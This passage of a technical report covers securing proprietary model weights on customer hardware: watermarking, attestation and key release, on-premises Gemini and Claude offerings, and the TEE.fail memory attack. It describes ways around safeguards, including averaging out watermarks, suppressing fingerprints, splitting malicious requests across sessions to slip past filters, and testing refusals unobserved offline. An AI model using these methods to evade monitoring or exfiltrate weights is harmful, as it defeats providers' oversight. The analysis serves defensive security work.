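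Training a separate marked model for each customer would be expensive. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, do the training once and assemble each copy from prepared parts. Their method, PPMoE, works on models whose layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A router in each layer sends every token to a few of them. The provider gives each customer a code of 16 symbols, each with four possible values, which allows about four billion codes. It prepares a small change to the weights for every value at every position, 64 in all, and adds the 16 that spell out the customer's code:

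W′ = W + D₁ + D₂ + … + D₁₆

W is the original table of weights, and each D is the change for one symbol. In normal use, the changes have little effect. When the input contains a secret trigger for one position, the matching change makes the router choose a particular expert, and that choice reveals the symbol.

A provider that obtains a leaked file can run it with the triggers and watch the router. It can also subtract the original weights and calculate which changes make up the difference. Liu and colleagues identified the right customer every time in tests with up to 10,000 customers. If a thief offers the model only as an online service, the provider can compare its answers with those expected from differently marked copies. This comparison took 128 queries per copy and recovered the complete code in 234 of 240 trials.

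The marks survive rounding, which matters because miqu was a rounded copy. Liu and colleagues recovered every code by comparing weights, even after two common rounding methods had cut the marked weights to two bits each, which is coarse enough to ruin the model. The marks also survived retraining, but the test was light, at 300 steps of two examples each. The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, and one fell from 67.4% to 62.7% on a set of school mathematics problems.

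Several customers could pool their copies and average the weights to obscure the marks. If four customers do this and three of them have the same symbol at one position, the change for that symbol appears at three-quarters of its normal strength. The provider can work out who took part from many such fractions. This gets harder as the number of customers grows, because more groups would produce the same fractions. With the standard code, Liu and colleagues could identify every member of a group of up to 20 when there were 100 customers, but only of a group of up to five when there were 10,000.

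A simpler kind of mark works in models of any design. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training a model to give unusual but sensible answers to secret questions, with a different set of questions for each customer. But whoever runs the model controls how its words are selected. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports an attack on this scheme that blocks the words the model is most likely to produce at certain points, and close variants of those words. The attack suppressed all 16 marks in the test model and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%.

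Such filtering protects only a thief who keeps the file private and sells access to the model. If the thief publishes the file, as happened with miqu, the provider can download it and run it without the filter. Even then, the mark identifies only the customer whose copy leaked. The customer still has to find out which employee took it, or whether an intruder did.

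## Releasing the key only to verified hardware: NVIDIA's reference design

On an ordinary server, administrators can read the decrypted weights, and the key service can't detect a modified container. *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (2026) describes an NVIDIA design meant to close both gaps. The serving software runs in a confidential virtual machine, and the key broker releases the key only after both the processor and the GPU pass attestation.

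The design is a blueprint for companies to adapt. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one working version, which uses Ubuntu Linux and key-management software from the security company Fortanix. It runs on Dell servers that each have two AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs.

### From encrypted delivery to the first answer

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

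1. The provider builds and signs a disk image with the serving software, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy on which hardware and software may receive the key. It loads the key and the policy into a key broker on the recipient's premises.
2. The recipient's staff set up the server, switch the GPU into confidential mode and assign it to the virtual machine.
3. They start the virtual machine from the provider's image. The machine records a fingerprint of the software as it loads.
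4. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number for one use only. A program inside collects reports from the processor and the GPU, tied to that nonce.
5. The verifier compares the reports with the approved values. It rejects old reports, unexpected software or firmware, disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong mode.
6. The key broker checks who is asking and what the verifier found, then sends the key through an encrypted channel.
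7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to accept requests.

The image should contain only what the service needs, such as the inference server, the GPU libraries and the program that collects the reports. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* requires the provider to disable remote login so that nobody can log in to the running machine and copy the weights.

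The fingerprint in step 3 is called a measurement. In a typical measured start, each piece of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the hardware combines the new hash with the value it already holds:

m′ = H(m ‖ H(c))

Here m is the measurement so far, c is the next piece of software, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. If an administrator changes one byte of the kernel, the final measurement no longer matches the approved value, and nobody can feasibly find another change that restores it. Legitimate updates also change the measurement, so the provider has to approve new values before a patched server can get the key, and security fixes take longer to reach the recipient.

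The nonce prevents an administrator from recording the reports of an honest start and replaying them after replacing the software. The administrator also controls the network between the broker and the virtual machine, but can't read the key in transit. In the version that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the protected software generates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The broker uses that public key to encrypt the model key, and only the software that produced the report has the private key needed to decrypt it.

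### What each signature proves

The procedure relies on several signatures, and each requires trust in a different company:

| Signature | What it proves | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's, on the disk image | The image is the one the provider built | The provider and its build system |
| The processor's, on its report | A genuine AMD or Intel chip started a protected virtual machine with these measurements | AMD or Intel |
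| The GPU's, on its report | A genuine NVIDIA GPU is running known firmware in confidential mode | NVIDIA |
| The attestation service's, on a combined certificate | Both reports passed and belong to the same virtual machine | Fortanix and whoever operates its software |

Without the combined certificate that Fortanix describes, an attacker could pair a report from a protected virtual machine with one from a GPU somewhere else.

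NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory, and software, firmware and the host can't read it. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for correct firmware. A provider therefore depends on NVIDIA for the chip, the key that identifies it and the values that define a healthy state. A site with no internet connection has to store the reference values in advance.

Checking the signature can't show whether someone has copied the signing key out of the chip. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* makes this point about a related scheme and notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. An attacker with the copied signing key could sign a false report for an unprotected machine and receive the model key.

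### Extending the protection to the GPU

GPUs are separate devices, so a processor that protects only its own memory would expose the weights when it sent them to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two ways to deal with this.

If a GPU or other AI accelerator has its own protected memory, encryption and attestation, the provider can release the key to the accelerator alone. The main processor then forwards encrypted data that it can't read, so none of the software running on it has to be trustworthy. The alternative, which NVIDIA's design uses, is to decrypt the weights in a protected virtual machine on the main processor, then encrypt them again and send them to the accelerator. Everything in that virtual machine therefore has access to the weights.

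Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) explains the GPU's side of the transfer. The GPU sets aside part of its memory as a protected region, and hardware firewalls block the host from accessing it. The GPU decrypts the incoming data only after its security components have verified the environment.

The other way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a protected region on the main processor. Hardware controls can restrict the accelerator to that region, or the designers can protect a whole virtual machine that includes the accelerator. Either way, the weights travel unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight". It is poorly suited to black-box distribution because the recipient can tap the connection, as in the Hermes attack.

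Both approaches require the accelerator to disable its memory dumps and performance counters, which engineers use for debugging. A large model also needs several GPUs, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the connections between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight GPUs together and encrypt the links between them.

### Who controls the key

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns control to separate parties, of which four matter most here:

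| Party | Controls | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, disk image, key-release policy | The recipient's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Data owner | Permitted users, incoming data, destination of answers, logging rules | Readable weights and keys |
| Platform operator | Host, firmware, network, storage | Readable weights, keys and the virtual machine's memory |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements and the settings of the key broker | Administration of the host or virtual machine |

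A recipient that runs its own servers is both data owner and platform operator. If it also administers the key broker, it can approve its own image that saves the weights, which defeats the other protections. NVIDIA leaves the division of roles to each deployment but says the provider should control the policy for the model key. That control is hard to maintain when the broker is on the recipient's premises.

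Pattern Labs and Anthropic are stricter about this. In their view, if anyone except the model owner hosts the key service and only software rules protect it, the host can technically decrypt the weights. They compare three locations:

- A cloud company's key service is convenient and often supports attestation already. But an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company itself might bypass the rules.
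- A machine that the model owner runs avoids those risks. The owner has to build the attestation checks correctly, and the recipient needs a working connection to it whenever the model starts.
- A key service inside the TEE never lets the key leave protected memory. It is difficult to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they stop.

An on-site broker can be reasonable if it has its own hardware protection, such as a separate TEE or a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys). Without that protection, the recipient's administrators could attack the broker instead of the model server.

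Providers also need to remove measurements of flawed versions from the approved list. If a provider fixes a flaw in its image but the broker still accepts the old measurement, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" (an enclave is another name for a TEE). NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve the previous values when they update an image, so that they can return to the old version if something goes wrong. This is sensible for recovering from a failed update, but after a security fix it can leave the flawed version approved, so the provider has to decide which old versions may still run.

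### Attacks that NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA says its design does not address a malicious image from the provider, vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, a compromised administrator of attestation or key release, side channels, physical attacks, or denial of service.

The malicious image endangers the recipient. The provider's software reads every prompt in plain text, and attestation shows only that it is the software the provider approved. The recipient can block the software's outgoing connections, as with an ordinary container, but must otherwise trust code it may not be able to read.

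NVIDIA's design differs from the white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic in how much the recipient should be able to read. NVIDIA wants the provider to keep both its source code and its weights private. It says the parties can usually rely on signed files, measurements and agreed rules for networks and logs, although some high-security customers may ask for a code review. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the protected program to be a generic loader that contains no secrets and whose source code every party can audit. The weights arrive later as encrypted data.

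Auditing the source is not enough if one party compiles the program alone, because that party could add code that isn't in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and should get an identical file. If the files match, the recipient knows that the measured program is the one it reviewed. The provider gives up little by sharing the source unless its serving software is a trade secret. The build would reveal nothing about the weights, which the recipient still couldn't inspect.

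Vulnerable inference code mainly threatens the provider. A user could exploit a bug in the server with a malicious request, take control inside the virtual machine and send the weights out disguised as answers. Attestation would still have succeeded, because the machine did start the approved software. Repeating it might not help, since a measurement taken at startup doesn't record what an attacker later changes in memory.

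A dishonest or hacked administrator at the key-release authority can get the key released to unauthorized software by adding its measurement to the approved list, without exploiting a bug. Providers can require two people to approve each change to the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a model needs to start.

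NVIDIA's design does not cover side channels or physical attacks, which are its most serious exclusions when the recipient owns the machine. It protects well against an administrator who uses ordinary tools, but it is not guaranteed to stop an owner who attaches probes to the hardware.

The platform operator can always deny service by switching the server off, but here, unlike in a public cloud, the operator is the recipient and would harm only itself. The provider can also deny service by withholding the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* covers an outage of the key broker and an emergency shutdown of key release, and after either one a server that restarts can't load its model. A hospital that installed the model locally to avoid depending on an outside service would still depend on the provider's permission.

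### RAND's two highest security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 4 (SL4) should probably defeat most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 should plausibly defeat most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

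RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4 and above, where it is available. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise its conditions, which NVIDIA's design meets only in part:

| RAND's condition | NVIDIA's design |
|---|---|
| The TEE resists physical attacks | Excluded |
| The key originates in the TEE and stays there | The provider supplies the key through a separate broker |
| Someone specifies, audits and signs the code in advance | Specified and signed, with an audit only if the parties want one |

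Confidential computing is also just one item on RAND's list. SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and SL5 for eight. At SL5, weights not in production use stay on a completely isolated network, and the model takes a constant time to answer, so that its timing leaks nothing. SL4 includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system. At one megabyte per second, for instance, stealing a 140-gigabyte model would take about 39 hours instead of under two minutes. RAND's experts disagreed sharply over whether such limits work without harming legitimate use.

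RAND wrote these measures for AI companies to apply at their own sites. Guards, supervised access and equipment inspections protect the weights there because the people who carry them out work for the weights' owner. In black-box distribution, the recipient employs those people. The measures still help against outside intruders, but a provider can't rely on them for protection against its customer. A customer's data centre does not reach SL4 just by following NVIDIA's design.

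In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that confidential computing for model weights was promising but not ready for production. Its experts agreed that the technology was promising but disagreed on most other questions about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on requirements that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. RAND believes a company can introduce these controls within six to 12 months.

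### Renewing and withdrawing access

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, but recommends repeating it regularly. A provider that withdraws the key can therefore stop a service from restarting, but a service that is already running has the weights in memory and may continue for months.

The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, addresses this with permission that expires. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes the manifest. It is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. Both the model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign it.

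The broker also keeps its own record of which manifest is valid. Without that record, a recipient could write a lenient policy, sign it with its own keys and present it as genuine. The first release otherwise works much as in NVIDIA's design, with a single-use nonce and a temporary key that ties the delivery to the attested machine.

After that, the serving software must renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop answering and wipe its key. A recipient whose licence the provider has ended can't keep using the model by disconnecting the server, because a missed renewal has the same result as a refusal.

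The rule works only if the serving software enforces it, so the provider has to build it into the software that the broker approves. The software needs a clock that the recipient can't turn back. It also has to erase the key from physical memory, and Siddique notes that changing a status in a Python program isn't enough to do that. It must also clear any weights it has already decrypted, because erasing the key doesn't remove them.

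A customer whose access is withdrawn still has the encrypted file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can store encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail. A former customer can do the same with its legitimate copy.

OPAQUE published 91 tests with the specification, and its software passes all of them. The tests check that the software verifies the manifest's signatures, refuses keys when it should, handles renewal, and tracks models derived from the original. In a public example, the broker released a key when Siddique requested it with the approved measurement and refused when he changed the measurement.

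Everything in that example ran as ordinary software. The key was a placeholder, and a program generated fake attestation evidence. The 91 tests likewise use artificial certificates in place of AMD's or Intel's, and they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU's report. They would catch a broker that accepts the wrong measurement, but they could miss a broker that misreads reports from real GPUs or a server whose memory protection doesn't work.

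According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on confidential AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. That is better evidence that the protocol works with real hardware, but a provider would still need to test the machines its customer plans to use.

### The same procedure for containers

Confidential containers let companies keep using Kubernetes, a system that many of them already use to start and manage containers across many machines. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* explains that Kubernetes still assigns each pod, a group of containers that run together, to a machine. But software called Kata Containers runs the pod inside a small virtual machine, which the processor protects like any other confidential virtual machine.

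The protection therefore comes from the virtual machine, not the container. The virtual machine also provides the stronger barrier that Wiz recommended to protect the host from malicious containers.

A program in the small virtual machine collects the processor's and GPU's reports and sends them to an external key broker. In the version Red Hat is developing with the open-source project Tinfoil, the weights are part of an encrypted container image. The virtual machine proves its state, receives the key, and only then downloads and decrypts the image in protected memory.

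Kubernetes adds another risk, because its administrators can normally run commands inside a running container. An administrator could use this access to copy the weights without reading the host's memory. The virtual machine therefore needs a policy that limits which outside requests it accepts, and in NVIDIA's design the verifier checks this policy. NVIDIA warns that confidential containers don't fix flaws in the application or guarantee availability, and that applications must encrypt their own network traffic and storage.

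Red Hat also wants attestation to work in both directions. The provider verifies the machine before releasing the key, and the user verifies the software before sending any data. A recipient benefits from the second check only if it knows what the measured software does, which again depends on whether it can audit the source.

### The cost in speed

NVIDIA advertises inference performance of up to 98% of normal with confidential mode on. In its own tests, NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion weights, on its HGX B300 system with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, the system produced 2.0% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second than with the mode off, and 4.9% fewer on average. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the loss was 1.0% to 3.6%, and 2.8% on average.

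At the worst of these figures, a recipient would need about 13 servers to do the work of 12. That overhead is small compared with homomorphic encryption's, because the GPU computes on unencrypted numbers and the extra work comes mainly from encrypting the data it exchanges with the processor.

The processor also adds a fixed overhead each time it sends the GPU a piece of work. Long prompts give the GPU more to do per piece, which probably explains why performance dropped less with them. A service that sends many small jobs, or constantly moves data to the GPU, could lose more performance than in NVIDIA's test.

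Several choices in the test favoured a low figure. NVIDIA used versions of the serving software that engineers had adapted to confidential mode, for instance by moving some data transfers off the critical path. It compared a confidential virtual machine with an ordinary one, so the result leaves out any overhead from using a virtual machine. It also measured a service in steady operation, so the result excludes the time needed to verify the machine and decrypt the weights at startup. That time hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it would delay each extra copy of a model that a company starts when demand rises.

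## Gemini and Claude in customers' own data centres

Google and Amazon both sell closed AI models that run in the customer's own building. Google locks the model inside a server that the customer buys. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), brings and runs the computers, while the customer provides a room and electricity.

In April 2025, Google announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, its line of cloud systems for customers' own sites (Shirodkar, 2025). TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini 2.5 Pro the first proprietary frontier model that companies would be able to run on their premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer their latest models this way. In December 2026, AWS announced that it would install models from both companies in customers' data centres.

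### Gemini on a server the customer buys

Google Distributed Cloud has a connected version, which stays online, and an air-gapped version, which has no link to outside networks. On the connected version, Gemini runs on only one hardware configuration, which Google Cloud specifies down to the disk drives. Before ordering the model, the customer has to buy and install a Dell XE9680 server with two Intel processors, two terabytes of main memory and eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs.

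The customer then sends Google the server's identification numbers and the access keys for its own subscription to an Intel service that supports attestation. A Google technician visits to install and configure the software. After that, the customer's administrators decide who may use the model and set up the network addresses that accept prompts.

Those administrators could read the weights of a model on an ordinary server. Here, the model runs in confidential virtual machines. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says these protect the weights and the prompts while they are in use.

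The overview describes attestation only through Intel's service. NVIDIA's reference design also checks the GPUs, where the weights are most of the time, and Google may do the same without mentioning it. The certified server uses an older generation of GPU than the NVIDIA systems that encrypt the links between GPUs, so someone who attached probes to the links between them might be able to read the intermediate results the GPUs exchange.

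Google keeps checking after the model has started. The server exchanges a regular signal with Google, called a heartbeat, over a connection that must stay open. If the heartbeat stops for more than 30 minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it resumes. In NVIDIA's design, attestation typically happens only once, and a service can keep running for months after its permission ends.

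Google Cloud's documentation lists only one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is lighter than the 2.5 Pro in the original announcement. This gives customers less than they would get from Google's cloud, but it also reduces Google's loss if someone defeats the protection.

### An appliance with no connection

An air-gapped server can't send a heartbeat, so every check has to happen on site. Google Cloud says its general air-gapped appliance already contains its own management server. In India, the telecoms company Airtel runs air-gapped Google systems with its own staff and no link to Google, according to TelecomTalk's *Airtel's Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity*.

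An offline Gemini server would presumably also need a local verifier and key broker, with the approved measurements loaded in advance. A local verifier can block altered software from starting, but it cannot receive notice that Google has since withdrawn its approval, whether because the contract has ended or the approved software turned out to have a flaw.

The US cloud company Cirrascale (2026) announced in April that it would supply Gemini in both connected and air-gapped form. Its chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He also said that if someone tampers with the machine, it shuts down and records a marker, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Cirrascale's press release mentions neither feature,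 so the only source for both is Driggers, whose company sells the product.

Keeping the model in volatile memory protects it if someone steals a disk drive, as ordinary encryption does. It would also leave a former customer no encrypted file to keep in case the key leaks. But only the confidential virtual machine hides the weights while the model is running.

It is also unclear how the appliance restarts after a power cut. Driggers said it has to connect to Google to load a new version, but he didn't explain where it gets the current version after an ordinary interruption. Google's connected server has six drives, totalling 92 terabytes, which store data for its confidential virtual machines and could hold an encrypted copy of the model. If the offline appliance has such a copy, a power cut erases only the readable model. Without one, a power cut at a site that allows no connections would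 end the service until someone brought a replacement.

Driggers didn't list what triggers the tamper marker either. Attestation can detect changed software, but not a probe that only listens to a connection, because the probe changes nothing that attestation measures.

The customer can put the appliance in its own building or in Cirrascale's data centre, and either party can own it. In Cirrascale's data centre, the confidential virtual machine must also hide the customer's prompts from Cirrascale's administrators.

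Customers can pay Cirrascale by the seat, by the token, or a flat fee for each appliance. Unlike a flat fee, billing by the token depends on a record of use. That makes it harder on an offline machine, where the only record is on the machine itself and the customer must not be able to change it.

### Claude and OpenAI models on machines that AWS runs

In December 2025, Amazon launched AI Factories, a service that installs dedicated AI equipment in customers' data centres. Amazon compared each installation to a private AWS Region (AWS divides its cloud into areas called regions). It added Claude to the service on 2 December 2026 (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026).

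Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) reports that the customer provides space and electricity, while AWS supplies the AI chips (either its own Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs), network, storage and software. The customer's staff use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the service AWS customers already use for models in the cloud.

Customers can choose among Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and, in only some regions, Claude Fable (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories. ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* adds that their availability depends on the country.

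ENTER.CO also points out that the customer doesn't download the model. The arrangement is closer to renting access than to black-box distribution, except that the computers are in the customer's building. The customer doesn't control the host, which was the recipient's strongest power in the earlier examples. AWS staff administer an AI Factory, and AWS already runs Claude in its own cloud. The customer physically possesses the machines and has the right to send prompts.

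AWS says that the hardware and firmware of its Nitro technology stop everyone, including AWS itself, from accessing a customer's workloads, which it calls "zero operator access". Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* reports that this covers both Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, and that Bedrock enforces it while a model is answering. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) describes Nitro v7 as a new generation of network cards that take over networking tasks from a server's main processor.

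AWS designs the Nitro cards and updates their firmware while the machines are running, so a customer has to trust AWS's technology to keep AWS out. NVIDIA's reference design is meant to avoid this by giving the host, the software and the key to different parties.

There is little operating experience yet. Wheatley writes that the Turkish bank Akbank is using Claude on its premises, but Infobae and Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) describe the bank only as interested. The Brazilian oil company Petrobras says it is exploring the service and still weighing the costs. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* found no stated price or general availability date.

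### What the companies promise about data and about weights

The sellers address their announcements to customers, so they have more to say about prompts and answers than about weights:

| Company | On the customer's data | On the model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Confidential virtual machines protect prompts in use | The same machines protect weights in use |
| Cirrascale | Prompts disappear by default when a session ends | The model is only in volatile memory, and the appliance shuts down after tampering |
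| AWS | Neither AWS nor the model's developer can see prompts and answers or train on them | AI Factories meet Anthropic's security requirements |

AWS's product page for AI Factories doesn't mention weights. The statement about Anthropic's requirements comes from reports of the launch and contains nothing an outsider could test. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one reason Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environments.

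The technology probably protects the weights more than its advertising suggests. Weights and prompts sit in the same chips' memory during inference, so a barrier that stops an administrator from reading the prompts should also stop them from reading the weights. But while the customer worries about AWS's staff, who work on the machines through software, Anthropic has to worry about the customer's staff, who can physically open the machines. A promise about operators doesn't establish that the weights are safe from people with that access.

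### Who can stop the model

A provider that can't read a customer's prompts may still be able to stop the customer's model.

With connected Gemini, Google can do this by no longer answering the heartbeat. Google Cloud presents the heartbeat as a security check, but it would also work as a way to end contracts. A customer that disconnected the server to keep using Gemini would gain half an hour. OPAQUE's custody scheme, with its regular renewals, works on the same principle.

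In an AI Factory, AWS operates the machines and the Bedrock service, so it can presumably cut off a customer's access much as it could in the cloud. Anthropic would have to act through AWS. The product page doesn't say whether Claude would keep working if the customer disconnected the site from AWS.

This limits what customers gain from having the machines on their premises. Akbank's executive vice-president, Gökhan Gökçay, told Amazon that Turkish banks must keep their systems and data in the country, and that the bank needs "sovereign infrastructure". An AI Factory in Turkey could meet that location requirement. But if a US government order forced AWS to stop serving the bank, the bank would lose access to the model, even though its data would still be in Turkey.

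Nobody outside the building can switch off an air-gapped server. The provider could build in an expiry date, using a clock the customer can't turn back, or rely on the contract and ask for the server's return. When Driggers called the appliance a time bomb, he was talking about tampering, not expiring licences. The lack of a remote switch may be a defence ministry's main reason to buy such a server, but it also makes Google's decision to hand over the model hard to reverse.

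### What happens in an outage

The heartbeat makes a local model depend on the internet. If a hospital's connection works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. Gemini never shuts down if that time is spread over about fifty ten-minute breaks, but one long break would leave the hospital without the model for more than eight hours, even though the server, its electricity and the local network are all working. A long failure of Google's attestation service would presumably shut down every customer's model at once.

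A deployment of connected Gemini also runs on a single server. If that server breaks, the service stops unless the customer has bought a second one. Cirrascale sells software that spreads requests across several appliances, which would help if one broke. A false alarm from the tamper marker during maintenance could also put a machine out of use while it is shipped back and forth.

AWS backs AI Factories with service-level agreements, according to Computertrends, and runs them to the same standards as its cloud regions. The customer doesn't need engineers who can repair the system, but AWS must be able to reach it in person or over a network.

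### How old versions are retired

Providers retire old models to save money, to remove security flaws or because a newer model behaves better. In its own cloud, a provider only has to stop offering the old version.

Google could do nearly the same with connected Gemini. If its attestation service stopped accepting the old software, the server would have to update or shut down within half an hour. A bank that had spent months testing an application on one version might object, though Google would probably give notice. AWS is in a similar position because it manages the software on site. Its product page says Nitro can receive firmware updates and bug fixes without interrupting service, but gives no schedule for retiring models.

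An offline appliance keeps its model version until the customer agrees to change it. Driggers described two ways to update the model. The customer can briefly connect the machine to Google over a private line, or, if the customer allows no connections at all, Cirrascale can wipe and remove the server and deliver another with the new model. Replacing the server ensures that the old copy is retired, but requires a delivery for every update.

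A customer with a stable, well-tested model may be happy to put off updating, which leaves any flaw in the old software in place. If Google fixes the flaw for other customers and publishes the fix, a dishonest administrator at the offline site can read what was wrong and try to use the flaw to get at the weights.

### Detecting misuse without seeing the prompts

When a developer runs its own model, it can search prompts for signs of misuse, such as someone preparing a cyberattack, and suspend the account. It can also compare accounts and notice that several people are trying the same method. Anthropic can't do this in an AI Factory if AWS's promise holds, since it covers the model's developer as well as AWS. Google has the same difficulty with prompts it has sealed in a confidential virtual machine.

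Anthropic has already accepted this loss in part of AWS's cloud. The companies introduced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which carries out long tasks on its own, on the same day as the on-site service. According to Infobae, Amazon says that the agents' inputs and outputs remain within AWS and that Anthropic doesn't access them.

Some safeguards work without anyone outside the data centre reading prompts or answers. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will also refuse them offline. A provider can also add a filter, a second program on the same machine that checks each prompt and answer and blocks those it classifies as harmful. If the filter runs inside the protected virtual machine, the customer's administrators can't remove it without making the software fail attestation.

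Filters of this kind check only the current input. If an employee asked for a piece of malicious software in ten harmless-looking parts over ten sessions, each request might pass. A provider monitoring its own service could connect the requests later, especially if another customer had tried something similar. When the model runs on the customer's premises, only the customer could do this, and only from records it had chosen to keep. Cirrascale's appliance deletes a session's prompts by default. An offline filter also becomes outdated between updates as people find new ways around it.

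When AWS introduced OpenAI's models to Bedrock in the cloud, it listed guardrails, which are filters, and CloudTrail, which logs activity, among the controls that its business customers rely on. These tools report their results to the customer, and they may work the same way in AI Factories, which use the same Bedrock interfaces. But neither the AI Factories page nor Google Cloud's overview of connected Gemini specifies which safety checks run on site or whether any of their results leave the building.

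A customer may be good at monitoring its own staff. A bank, for example, has a strong reason to catch an employee who uses Claude to plan a fraud, and it knows far more about that employee than Anthropic does. Monitoring by the customer fails when its management approves of the misuse, as when a security agency uses the model for surveillance the provider forbids. Then the only restraints are the model's refusals and the filter, and the agency can test them as often as it likes without anyone outside noticing.

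A provider could have the filter report only how many requests it blocked in each category, rather than the prompts themselves. The connected version of Gemini already has a permanent connection to Google that could carry such a report. If customers could audit the reporting software, they could confirm that it sent nothing else. Some would still object, because even a count reveals something about their work. The provider also couldn't tell from a count whether the requests came from a hospital toxicologist or someone planning a poisoning, and would have to ask the customer.

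## What the owner of the machine can measure: TEE.fail and the power-analysis experiments

A confidential virtual machine hides a model from administrators who use ordinary software tools. But a recipient that owns the server can also open its case, and NVIDIA's reference design treats physical attacks as out of scope. That seemed tolerable when such attacks required a laboratory, and earlier work put the cost of equipment for tapping a server's memory at about $170,000. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on current Intel and AMD servers that needs less than $1,000 of equipment.

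### Recognising values in encrypted memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and gives access to the signals passing through. They built it from secondhand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the signals with a logic analyser that was cheap because it was outdated and that its makers hadn't intended for this kind of work.

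The interposer records only encrypted data. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, explains that the processor mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same content looks different at two addresses. But nothing changes from one write to the next. For a key k, an address a and content x, the memory module holds

c = E(k, a, x)

As long as k stays the same, the same x at the same a always produces the same c. Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at address 500 and updates it four times:

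| Write | Content at address 500 | What the interposer records (shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 8F3A |
| 2 | Yes | 21C7 |
| 3 | No | 8F3A |
| 4 | No | 8F3A |

An observer can't decrypt 8F3A but can see that the first, third and fourth answers are the same. An observer who also knows that the program always starts with "No" can work out all four. When there are more possible values, the observer can build a dictionary by watching the program handle known values and noting the ciphertext of each.

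This works only for values from a small set, so it can't read most weights directly. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list in a dictionary. The researchers therefore targeted cryptographic keys.

### Recovering Intel's signing key

The attacker needs administrator access as well as a soldering iron. Intel's protection requires at least eight memory modules, which gives 16 channels, and the interposer could monitor only one. Chuang and colleagues worked out which addresses belong to which module, then changed the operating system so that the data they wanted travelled over the monitored channel. They also forced the processor to send data out of its caches (small memories inside the chip, which the interposer can't monitor) and controlled the pace of the protected program, so that they could match each recording to a step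 of the computation.

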